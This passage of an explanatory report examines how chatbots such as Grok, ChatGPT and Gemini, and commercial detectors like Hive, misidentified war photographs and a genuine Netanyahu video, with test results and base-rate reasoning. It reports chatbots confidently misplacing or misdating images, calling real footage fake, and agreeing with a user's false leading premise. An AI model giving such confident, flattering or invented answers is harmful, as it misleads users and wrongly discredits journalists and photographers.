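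Trump's remark was about missile fragments, not the graves. The Democracy Now! headline *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* broadened it to images of the school. Trump cited no detector or chatbot, and he didn't call the images fake. He said only that they might be, which is true of nearly any image a viewer hasn't checked. This resembles the appeal to uncertainty that Schiff and colleagues tested, and Trump drew a similar conclusion, telling Yingst he didn't think a conclusive report was possible.

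Trump had sounded more confident in June. Reuters' *Trump says 'nobody' attacked Iran girls' school 'on purpose'* (2026) describes him citing an investigation to support that claim. Reuters had already reported that an initial internal US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible.

The evidence also went well beyond photographs of fragments, and most of it would stand even if those photographs were fake. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, told Democracy Now! that a Tomahawk's profile is visible in footage of a second wave of strikes, and that only the United States had this missile in the war. But the school was hit in the first wave, at around 11.20 in the morning, so the footage doesn't show the strike on the school. Investigators who spoke to PolitiFact checked a strike video for its place, its date and signs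 of AI, and found nothing irregular. The video shows a missile hitting the area next to the school, not the school itself, and they inferred from the smoke and the distance that the same attack probably hit the school. That inference is reasonable, and the military's own initial finding supports it.

### How a model arrives at the wrong country

A chatbot that can't identify a photograph may still supply a country, a date, a child's name and a photographer, whereas a person would usually admit to not knowing. This probably starts with how chatbots search, since most of the models in the Tow Center's test looked for a description of the picture rather than the picture itself. In an example from CJR, one of ChatGPT's models mistook a damaged house in Morocco, photographed after the 2023 earthquake, for one in Ukraine. The picture showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, a description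 that could fit either place.

The same thing could easily happen with a photograph of a thin child in a woman's arms. If a search for those words found fifty published pictures from Yemen and two from Gaza, a model that goes by the most common caption would answer Yemen every time, including for the two from Gaza. A reverse image search either finds the same picture or finds nothing, however many similar ones exist.

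Training can push a model the same way. The data used to train a model months ago cannot include a three-day-old photograph, but it can include older pictures of famine and years of captions. CJR suspects that a similar imbalance caused another error. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photo of Pope Leo XIV but identified the man as one of his predecessors, usually Francis, of whom far more pictures exist. They then got the date wrong as well, since an early misidentification tends to cause further errors.

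This also helps explain why false answers can be so detailed. Rodi Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, and one of his pictures shows a girl similar in age and features to the girl in Gaza. Another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, took a picture with a caption about a Yazidi girl fleeing Sinjar. If Grok drew on material about these pictures, much of its answer was accurate but described a different photograph. Dirga searched both men's work for a picture matching Hana's and found none. When a chatbot labels a picture as old, readers can make the same check by asking to see the old picture and comparing the two.

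The wording of a question can make a chatbot more likely to misdate a picture. One user gave Grok a false date, asking "is this picture from 2014" and whether the account that posted it was propagandist. Grok's reply began with "Yes", cited Reuters and "multiple fact-checks", and criticised the account. But users aren't to blame for every error. The person who asked what year Sanders's pictures were from worded the question fairly neutrally and still got the wrong answer, 2016.

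Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected that one cause of Grok's errors was its published system prompt, its developer's standing instructions. The prompt included instructions to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial query and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This could lead a model to discount the news agency that took the photograph, which is the best source available. Louis de Diesbach, who researches the ethics of technology, told AFP that Grok has strong biases in line with the ideology of its owner, Elon Musk.

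Neither idea can be the whole explanation. Le Chat and Gemini come from other companies, yet Le Chat also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen and Gemini also misplaced the graves. Grok has also made mistakes that favour the opposite side. In Full Fact's 2026 trial, it accepted as real a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral and another of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Political bias may still make some errors more likely than others, but a few famous mistakes cannot show this, because fact-checkers write about the answers that spread.

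The relapses have a simpler explanation. As Diesbach put it, a user's complaint does not change the chatbot's training data or later tuning. A correction can affect the rest of that conversation, and the model may find it in a later search, but the next person to ask may get an answer based on other pages. On X, those pages can include posts by people repeating Grok's earlier mistake. Nobody outside the company can see which posts shaped a particular reply, so this loop is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of what happened in July 2025.

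Agreement between chatbots is therefore weak evidence. Grok and Le Chat both answered Yemen, but if both relied on the same resemblance, the second answer added almost nothing to the first. Disagreement is more useful, because a user who got Turkey from one chatbot and Indonesia from another would know that at least one was wrong.

Diesbach thinks nobody should use chatbots to verify facts. He also said a chatbot might typically answer that such a picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or any country with famine. That is about as much as anyone can tell from the image alone when it is a close-up of a starving child with no sign or landmark in view. This answer is an abstention, meaning the chatbot declines to give a verdict that the evidence does not support, and it would have spared Caron and Libération the accusations.

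His ban goes too far for people who can check the AI's answers. Full Fact's *From London to Java* reports that AI helped its staff locate a video captioned as being from London. A reverse image search had already led them to a TikTok post with a location marker for an Islamic school in Indonesia, so they also had evidence they could examine themselves.

### Two tests, in 2025 and 2026

These errors were common in the summer of 2025, when the Tow Center tested chatbots on ten photographs and found only 5 per cent of their answers fully correct. A fact-checker could have traced each photograph fairly quickly with a reverse image search. GPT-5, the newest model tested, gave the correct place, date and photographer just over a quarter of the time. Perplexity did so only for the photograph of the flood in Valencia.

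Every chatbot also called at least one of these genuine photographs AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which the company marketed as great at visual reasoning, did so with six of the ten. Sometimes a model accepted a downloaded file but rejected a screenshot of the same picture, or the reverse, so the answer could depend on which copy a user had. Longer "deep research" modes gave more answers but did not reliably give more correct ones.

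GPT-5 wrote that a thorough reverse search had not found one picture of destruction in Gaza in reputable outlets or agencies, and it inferred that such a striking scene, if real, would have appeared there. A Reuters photographer had taken the picture. The inference wasn't foolish, and Dawn's checkers began with the same step when they found no trace of the funeral picture in credible media. But they then looked for flaws in the image and found some. A missing match is evidence only if the search would have found the picture had it been there, and GPT-5's search evidently would not have.

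Image search doesn't protect people from misinformation if an unreliable summary comes with it. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact staff used Google Lens to search for stills from misleading videos they had already fact-checked. The AI overviews gave misleading information about at least ten of the videos.

The Tow Center's ten photographs are too few to rank the chatbots precisely. In August 2026, Full Fact published a more recent trial, built around live claims. Its reporters questioned three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 before and after each fact-check went online.

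Full Fact lists 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. Many entries cover several models that failed on the same claim, and a few concern text rather than pictures. Full Fact did not say how many answers were right, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Its staff had thought the claims worth checking, which probably makes them harder than the average question.

About ten of the entries are misplacements like those from Gaza and Minab. Grok said a fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv. It also said a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched the Glasgow video to a residential fire on a named street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024, and said the Israeli outlet N12 had posted it first. As with the Yazidi girl, users could not tell from the precise details that the answer was wrong. One Gemini model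 also dated the Glasgow video to October 2024.

The most common error in the list, however, was calling a fake real. Models made this error with AI-generated pictures of Earth from the Artemis II mission and of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. The list includes only one genuine video that a model wrongly called AI-generated, which showed a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. The Tow Center, by contrast, found that chatbots reject real photographs. The results differ largely because the tests used different material. The Tow Center used only genuine pictures, so its chatbots had no fakes to accept. Full Fact mostly examined false claims, so its models had fewer chances to reject something true. Neither test shows which mistake is more common in ordinary use.

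Google objected that its models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that its models had received links instead of images. Both objections concern how closely the trial resembles what the public uses. Full Fact ran all the models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers, instead of the consumer apps, because it could not tell which version people were getting in the apps. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't make the results representative. OpenAI's point about links is the stronger of its two complaints. A model that has only a link to a post may never receive the picture, in which case its answer is poor evidence of how well it reads pictures. It still should have abstained, though, and people might well paste in links too.

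Google's complaint about old models is only partly right. Full Fact described Gemini 3 as Google's most recent generation at the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in nine of the 39 entries. That model mistook the market fire for AI-generated content, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its article. X did not respond.

Chatbots corrected some of their errors after publication, but not all. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected itself after Full Fact published its article. With the Artemis picture, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok also corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but in the same answer denied that he was mayor of New York.

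Neither test covers models released since August 2026, and newer ones may do better. Two days after Full Fact's results came out, NPR published a more encouraging test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It used 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, about false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline. But a chatbot can look up a false story directly when a question puts it into words, whereas it has to find a photograph before it can find out where the photograph comes from.

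## Grok and an AI detector reject a genuine Netanyahu video

On 15 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu posted a genuine video of himself getting a coffee, to show that he was alive. When X users asked about the video that day, Grok labelled it a deepfake. Other users cited Hive, a commercial AI detector, which rated the video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

### How the rumour grew

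Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the rumours to 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother Iddo. Over the next few days, people read hidden meaning into ordinary news. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and someone interrupted a Sky News interview to tell the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the president wanted him. One post of the Bessent clip captioned "Netanyahu is dead" got 8.3 million views.

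Outsiders had little independent evidence against such guesses. In *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, Lubell and Elwelly (2026) reported for Reuters that Netanyahu had visited missile-hit towns, a hospital and military bases since the war began, but with little or no press present. They also reported that his own office had distributed the videos, so viewers were relying on an interested party for signs that he was alive. Iranian state media, which had the opposite interest, aired the rumours that he was dead or injured.

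On 12 March Netanyahu gave a press conference by video link, and a blurry still from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. The apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm below the little finger, and clearer copies show five fingers. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, quotes a Grok post of 13 March saying that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and calling this a classic AI artifact. The Free Press Journal found that Grok gave the opposite answer elsewhere, describing the finger as an optical illusion.

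The apparent extra finger was weak evidence that the video was fake. Chopra (2026) pointed out for AFP, in *What's real anymore?*, that advanced generators have largely stopped producing extra fingers. Even a fake speech would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because politicians' offices also use AI while the politician is alive, as Netanyahu's did for his Farsi clip.

In the café video, Netanyahu held up both hands and invited viewers to count his fingers. Grok told one user that "nothing like this real event exists" and another that it was "100% sure", according to NDTV (2026). One of its reasons was that it had found no report of the visit, which was weak evidence on the day of the visit. It also said that "the original post" described the video as unreleased AI technology. Netanyahu's Hebrew caption said only, "They say I'm what? Watch". Grok had apparently mistaken an accuser's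 post for Netanyahu's and read the accusation as an admission.

The next day Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article headlined "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake". *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) found that the article included a screenshot of an X post showing an AI detector's result. Netanyahu meanwhile posted another video, which showed him greeting people outdoors. Users noticed that a ring on his finger seemed to vanish in some frames, and volunteers wrote a Community Note that cited the ring and called the footage fake. Chowdhury attributes the vanishing ring to dropped frames or compression, which is a much more likely explanation, so the volunteers had made the same sort of mistake as Grok.

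On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in a video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, joking about a "punch card" of Iranian leaders to kill. Grok told one user that the video was "satirical AI-generated content" with invented dialogue. According to NDTV, it told another that the video was "authentic real-world footage", citing natural walking, consistent shadows and realistic blinking. The second answer was right, but a good fake would have had those qualities too. Huckabee replied to Grok that he had been there.

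According to a count Tuquero cites, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. The count doesn't show how many people believed the rumour, since anyone mocking or correcting it might use the same words. Some of the suspicion was reasonable. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats, had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Alberto Fittarelli, a Citizen Lab researcher, observes in the group's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) that the risk "cuts both ways".

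### How journalists confirmed the visit

Reuters confirmed the location by matching the interior in the video to file pictures of the Sataf café, on the outskirts of Jerusalem. Tuquero found the same beams and shelves in a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. But a forger could have copied a real café, so the date needed separate evidence. Reuters found it in several photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. These were the most useful evidence in the dispute because they showed the same visit and did not come from Netanyahu's office.

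The sceptics' clues had ordinary explanations. A masked man in the background did not prove that the footage dated from the Covid pandemic, because bodyguards from Israel's Shin Bet security service have worn masks before to hide their identities. Users also thought they saw the year 2024 on a receipt or the till's screen. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime disinformation, told Euronews that they had been looking at poor copies and that a clearer one shows 2026. The Free Press Journal reported allegations that some people had edited the date on the screen, so a few users may have correctly read "2024" in an altered copy of the video.

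GetReal Security, a company that Hany Farid co-founded, also examined the file and found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, although they too read the date as 2026. BOOM sent the video to WITNESS's rapid response force for suspected deepfakes, where three independent teams judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts examined the area and attributed the anomaly to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. The experts' software therefore raised false alarms too, but they could investigate the cause, which a user who has only a screenshot of a percentage cannot do.

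### Why Hive's score may have been so high

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a report for NewsGuard, suggest that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the video's background and that this caused Hive's error. The WITNESS teams similarly thought the video may have been filmed in portrait mode, a common phone setting that keeps a face sharp and blurs the background. GIJN lists the iPhone's version among the camera features that already use AI. If either explanation is right, software had changed part of the picture, but Netanyahu's outing for coffee was real. The same is true of Khanna's football photo and of news photographs that carry a watermark after somebody has sharpened them with AI.

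Neither explanation is certain. Hive did not answer two emails from NewsGuard. When NewsGuard later used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds of 15 genuine images, Hive's detector flagged only about 27 per cent of them. Light AI edits can therefore cause the detector to flag a genuine image, but they usually don't, at least with still images.

Hive often identifies fakes correctly. In April it gave an AI-detection score of 92.7 per cent to a video of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, walking away from Netanyahu at the United Nations. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Giorgia Meloni Ignoring, Walking Away From Benjamin Netanyahu*, found that no news outlet had reported the incident and that the video showed the UN seal on a wall where the real hall has none. But this fake scored lower than the genuine café video, so anyone comparing the two scores would have trusted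 the wrong video.

Chopra reports that other detectors reached the opposite conclusion about the café video. The people who posted the 96.9 per cent result could choose among tools, much as Ñáñez could have chosen among Gemini's answers. Some people in this war went further and circulated fabricated heatmaps.

### Five detectors and 45 war images

In an audit published on 8 May 2026, NewsGuard tried to find out how common such errors are. Blachez and colleagues took 15 genuine images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the New York Times and Google Earth, and made two altered copies of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The light edit only improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for instance by adding smoke to an intact nuclear facility or making a ship appear to sink. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five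 detectors, and counted any score of 50 per cent or more as a verdict that the image was AI-generated.

| Detector | Genuine images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 14 of 15 (93.33%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (6.67%) | 87% | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | "nine", or 73.33% |
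| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The five tools gave 75 verdicts on genuine images, and ten of these, or 13.33 per cent, were wrong. Error rates for individual tools ranged from zero to 40 per cent. Hive's result for heavy edits contains a mistake, because nine of 15 is 60 per cent, while 73.33 per cent would be 11 of 15. With either figure, Hive and Sightengine, the only tools that accepted every genuine image, missed more heavy edits than the other three. A detector that seldom flags images will make fewer false accusations but miss more fakes.

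At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, partly because the companies are not all trying to detect the same thing. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said his company's model will classify a real image as manipulated if it finds traces of an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. ScamAI's model could therefore flag a lightly edited photograph that Sightengine's does not, and both results would be correct by each company's definition. A user who sees only the label "AI-generated" can't tell that the companies mean different things by it.

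This doesn't excuse the ten errors on untouched images. The companies blamed poor image quality, resizing and compression. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said pictures from conflict zones also often have blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, which can mislead a detector. If so, these tools are least reliable on the pictures people most often dispute. ScamAI advertises 95.3 per cent accuracy and AI or Not 98.9 per cent, but a single accuracy figure combines errors on fakes with errors on genuine pictures, and depends on which pictures the company tested.

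Fifteen images are also a small sample. If they were a random sample of war photographs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ZeroGPT's false-positive rate would be about 4 to 48 per cent. The error-free results are also uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags one genuine picture in 20 has a 46 per cent chance of making no errors on 15.

### A larger test

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 24 detectors and AI models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs. Most of the fakes had circulated online with claims about real events. The researchers did not test Grok or any of NewsGuard's five tools, so their results cannot confirm the audit's figures, but they show the same trade-off on far more pictures.

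The ten dedicated image detectors caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs, with false-positive rates ranging from under 2 to 26 per cent. Each had averaged a higher score on eight older collections of test images, and one fell from 95 per cent to 61 on a measure that gives fakes and photographs equal weight. Small edits were especially hard to detect. Most of the models accepted both versions as real in 17 of 20 pairs of an edited picture and its original.

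General-purpose AI models did better. The eight that Yu and colleagues tested caught 52 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 6 per cent of the real photographs. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the real photographs. One advantage of these models is that they can use information about events. Kimi, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

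These models also relied on the words and marks around a picture. When the researchers cropped 126 fakes to remove captions, watermarks and other surroundings, the general-purpose models' average detection rate fell by almost 13 percentage points, and one GPT model's fell from 62 per cent to 34. Grok used the same two kinds of evidence to judge the café video, and both misled it. It had no information about the event, which had only just happened, and the post it took for the original said the video was AI-generated. The benchmark can't show how often such false captions make a model reject a genuine picture, because its genuine photographs had no surrounding posts.

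### How often a flag is right

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of genuine pictures that it flags. A person looking at a flagged picture wants to know what share of flagged pictures are fake. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the pictures checked that are fake.

Suppose people use ZeroGPT to check 150 disputed images, each either genuine or heavily edited, and it performs as it did in the NewsGuard audit.

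| | One in ten altered | Half altered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 15 | 75 |
| Altered images flagged (93.33%) | 14 | 70 |
| Genuine images | 135 | 75 |
| Genuine images flagged (20%) | 27 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14 of 41, or 34% | 70 of 85, or 82% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. In the first, there are so many more genuine images than altered ones that the 20 per cent of genuine images it wrongly flags outnumber the altered images it catches, even though it catches nearly all of them. Two in three flags are therefore wrong. Because the 20 per cent is uncertain, the share of flags that are correct, given as 34 per cent, could be anything from about 18 to 71 per cent.

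Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula for the share of a detector's flags that are right: πT / (πT + (1 − π)F), where π is the base rate of fakes, T is the share of fakes that the detector catches and F is its false-positive rate. In their example, a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine items. If 1 per cent of all items are fake, only about 48 per cent of its flags are right. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's results from the larger test, about 81 per cent of flags would be right if one picture in ten were fake, and 28 per cent if one in a hundred were.

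Nobody knows what share of disputed political pictures are AI-generated. AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the war by the start of April, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. If the same share of disputed pictures were AI-generated, a ZeroGPT flag would be right between 54 and 61 per cent of the time. But AFP counted only false claims. People also dispute genuine pictures, as they did at the café, and including them would lower the share involving AI.

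### Why a score is not a probability

Hive's users read 96.9 per cent as the chance that the café video was fake. The detector had been trained to give fakes high scores and genuine material low ones. Its scores can be read as probabilities only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97 of every 100 items it scores at 97 per cent are fake. Even then, the calibration holds only for material like that used to test it, with a similar proportion of fakes.

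Suppose, generously, that Hive's scores were perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the videos were fake. A score of 96.9 per cent would then be about 31 times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one. Suppose also that a viewer initially saw a 1 per cent chance that a prime minister's official account would post a wholly fabricated visit to a real and easily checked café. The score should raise that estimate to about 24 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate further but far from proof that Netanyahu was dead. Hagin applied similar reasoning when he told BOOM that he asks for much stronger proof of fakery when a video comes from an official government account than when it is a random TikTok clip.

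Turning a score into a verdict also requires a threshold. NewsGuard used 50 per cent, a common choice but one with no special justification. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes a trial of 99 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, to find the one that worked best on a set of test pictures, and adds that the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone who thinks it worse to call a genuine picture fake than to miss a fake should set the threshold high. A higher threshold would not have helped here, since any threshold high enough to clear the café video would also have cleared the fabricated one of Meloni.

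A threshold that works on one set of pictures may fail on another. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) attributes many missed fakes to this mismatch and reports large gains from a simple correction to the scores. Developers can make this correction, but someone using a detector through a web page can't. The way a file has been saved can also affect the result. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on images with eight histories of encoding and compression. The results for half of the images barely changed, but for 33 per cent the verdict changed under at least one history.

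Running the picture through several detectors can make a false alarm more likely. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors had a false-positive rate more than nine times that of one detector used alone. If 1 per cent of pictures were fake, 87 per cent of the combination's alerts would be false, against 43 per cent for the single detector. Detectors can also make the same mistake, as Grok and Le Chat did over Yemen, and several might misjudge the same artificially blurred background. The café's own photographs were not open to that kind of error, because they came from other cameras and people could see Netanyahu in them without a detector.

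## False forensic analysis of photographs from Tehran

A real detector produced the incorrect 96.9 per cent score for Netanyahu's café video. Earlier in March 2026, X users had used weaker evidence to dispute genuine photographs from Tehran. In one case the analysis was probably invented, and in the other someone ran a real forensic method on the wrong file.

### Heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, an outlet with ties to the Iranian state, and the Telegraph and the Guardian published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured overlays of the pictures, which the user called heatmaps, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. The user concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images" (quoted in anlen and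 Alimardani, 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*).

In image forensics, a heatmap colours each area of a picture according to how irregular the software rates it. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the verification group MeVer, said these heatmaps did not highlight anything meaningful. He added that detectors for AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture, while maps of suspicious patches are more typical of older manipulation, such as painting over part of a photo in Photoshop. İlke Demir, whose startup Cauth AI works on the origins of content, believed that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. Their colour key had the nonsensical labels "Low / High / Map".

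Both experts judged by appearance, and nobody has shown which program made the overlays. Still, real forensic software would be unlikely to print that key. An image generator easily could, since it can draw something that looks like a heatmap without measuring anything. The chatbot answers had the same weakness as the one Ñáñez published, because the accuser could choose which ones to post.

Kouchari responded on Instagram with pairs of pictures labelled "Original" and "Edited". The same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas appeared in identical positions, with flat natural light in one version and heavy processing in the other. As anlen and Alimardani note, such edits may include AI filters, so the files, like Khanna's football photo, may be pictures of a real scene that AI has partly altered. Kouchari wrote that even raw photos would not convince his accusers. He was probably right,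 since a determined sceptic could say that he had generated the "original" too. He later deleted the post.

A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, captured the same scene seconds later from a different position, with different victims in view. The same wire service distributed both men's pictures, so this corroboration is not fully independent, but it is much stronger evidence than a heatmap of unknown origin.

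### Error level analysis of a screenshot

On 9 March the New York Times published a photograph by Arash Khamooshi of a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square, celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI) called the picture "manufactured" and "fabricated". TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the supposed signs: a uniform noise texture across the crowd, oddly clean values around the fountain, and flags spread so evenly that someone might have copied and pasted them.

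ERFI's evidence included error level analysis (ELA), a method that Neal Krawetz introduced in 2007. *Basics of Image Forensics* (doch88, 2025) describes how the analyst saves the picture again as a JPEG at a chosen quality, then subtracts the new version from the old one. In the resulting map, bright areas changed a lot and dark areas changed little.

The method works because JPEG saves space by rounding the numbers that describe a picture. Suppose it rounds to the nearest ten, and one number in a photograph of a public square is 43. The first save turns this into 40. Someone then pastes in a flag from another file, where the corresponding number is 37, and saves the result at such high quality that neither number changes. An analyst saves the file again, rounding to the nearest ten. The 40 stays at 40, but the 37 becomes 40. The difference between the two versions is zero in the square and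 three in the flag, so the flag shows up as a brighter patch when the analyst displays the differences as an image.

If someone uploads the doctored picture to a platform that also rounds to the nearest ten, the flag's value of 37 becomes 40 before the analyst sees it. This removes the evidence of the paste, so the analysis finds no difference anywhere. A screenshot is even worse because the phone resizes the picture to fit the screen and saves it as a new file, along with any buttons and text around it. ELA then mostly measures how the phone saved the screenshot, and the sharp edges of the lettering add bright areas unrelated to the photograph.

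ERFI had made this mistake. In *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) found that ERFI had run at least some of its tests on screenshots of an Instagram post, with parts of the page still visible. FotoForensics, a website that offers ELA, gives a similar warning in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about uploads from Apple's mobile browser. The browser compresses each picture again, so the analysis detects that save and not the original.

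The signs ERFI cited would have meant little even in a good copy. According to FotoForensics' *Error Level Analysis*, an unaltered JPEG should have roughly the same error level throughout, except that smooth areas usually appear darker than sharp edges. An even texture across a crowd is therefore not suspicious, and smooth water or paving could explain the clean values around the fountain. ELA is also poorly suited to detecting pictures generated entirely by AI, since every part of such a picture may have the same compression history.

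ERFI also published a "normal map" of the screenshot. In 3D graphics, a normal map records which way each point on a surface faces, so that software can calculate how light falls on it. A flat photograph contains no such measurements, so the program turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns, whether the picture is genuine or fake. Silverman and Mantzarlis call this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

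On 11 March a Times spokesperson, Nicole Taylor, replied that the photograph was genuine and that Khamooshi had taken it on 9 March. Taylor said the analysis was "dishonestly based on a re-posted version" and misrepresented how image compression normally works. The technical point is correct, but dishonesty is harder to show. Silverman and Mantzarlis thought ERFI did not understand the tools, which seems at least as likely, since ERFI published screenshots in which anyone could see the mistake.

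ERFI later deleted the posts that called the photograph manufactured or fabricated. By then the first post in its thread had more than 600,000 views, and conservative commentators, including Mark Levin and Eyal Yakoby, had accused the Times of spreading Iranian propaganda. Some accounts also claimed that the photograph dated from 2020, which contradicts the claim that someone had fabricated it. According to anlen and Alimardani, many Iranians abroad already believed that AI had made the picture. They also say that the false analysis reached far more people than any correction would, which is plausible, but they give no figures for the correction's audience.

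### Trump on a carrier, boats and a rally

On 15 March President Trump made a broader claim about Iranian crowds, which Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 3.15.26* (2026) transcribes in full. He said that pictures of about 250,000 people in a square declaring their love for Khamenei were "totally AI generated" and that the rally "never took place." He said he had found out that day, without saying how, and argued that anybody who knew Iran would know so many people would not praise Khamenei. He did not mention ERFI, the Times photograph or any forensic test.

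It isn't clear which pictures Trump meant. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reported that a brief search by Reuters found no Western report with the figure of 250,000. The number may well be wrong, but Reuters and many other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei became leader, which are good evidence that people gathered. Photographs cannot show how many came willingly, or what the rest of the country thought.

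At least one fake about Khamenei's appointment did circulate. *FAKE Video Shows Iranian Crowd Cheering For Cardboard Cutout* (Tereszcuk, 2026) examined a video of a crowd hailing a cardboard figure of the new leader. The altered video mocked a real event, and the original showed the crowd hailing a framed photo.

Trump's claim that Iran had falsely shown the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire was better supported. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they had hit the ship, and US Central Command replied that the missiles "didn't even come close." Central Command had an interest in denying a hit, but the videos of the burning ship were fake. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, traced one to June 2025 and found that it apparently came from the video game Arma 3, so it was probably not made with AI. NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft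 carrier?* identified another as AI-generated and found that it had been online since August 2025.

His third example was wrong. He said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that AI had generated the pictures of them. Cai reported that Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of explosive-laden Iranian boats appearing to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died.

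Trump's call for treason charges was about the carrier, not the rally. Shortly before he spoke to reporters, he wrote on Truth Social that Iran had worked "in close coordination" with the media to show the carrier burning, and that outlets behind the story should face treason charges. He gave no evidence of coordination, and Cai found that Western outlets had not widely picked up Iran's claim.

A day earlier, on 14 March, Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had warned those running "hoaxes and news distortions" to correct course before their licences came up for renewal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Carr threatens to strip broadcasters of FCC licenses over Iran coverage*, he was reposting Trump's complaint about a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had damaged five US refuelling planes, not a complaint about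 AI images. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that none of the outlets in Trump's complaint was a broadcaster. In his post the next day, Trump said he was "thrilled" that Carr was looking at licences. Stations deciding whether to show images of a disputed crowd now had to consider how the regulator might react as well as the evidence.

Trump had also told the reporters that people needed to be very careful with AI. On 30 August he posted an AI-generated video with a caption about Iran's Kharg Island being "blown to smithereens". Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) found no reports of such an attack.

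### The fakes that newsrooms published

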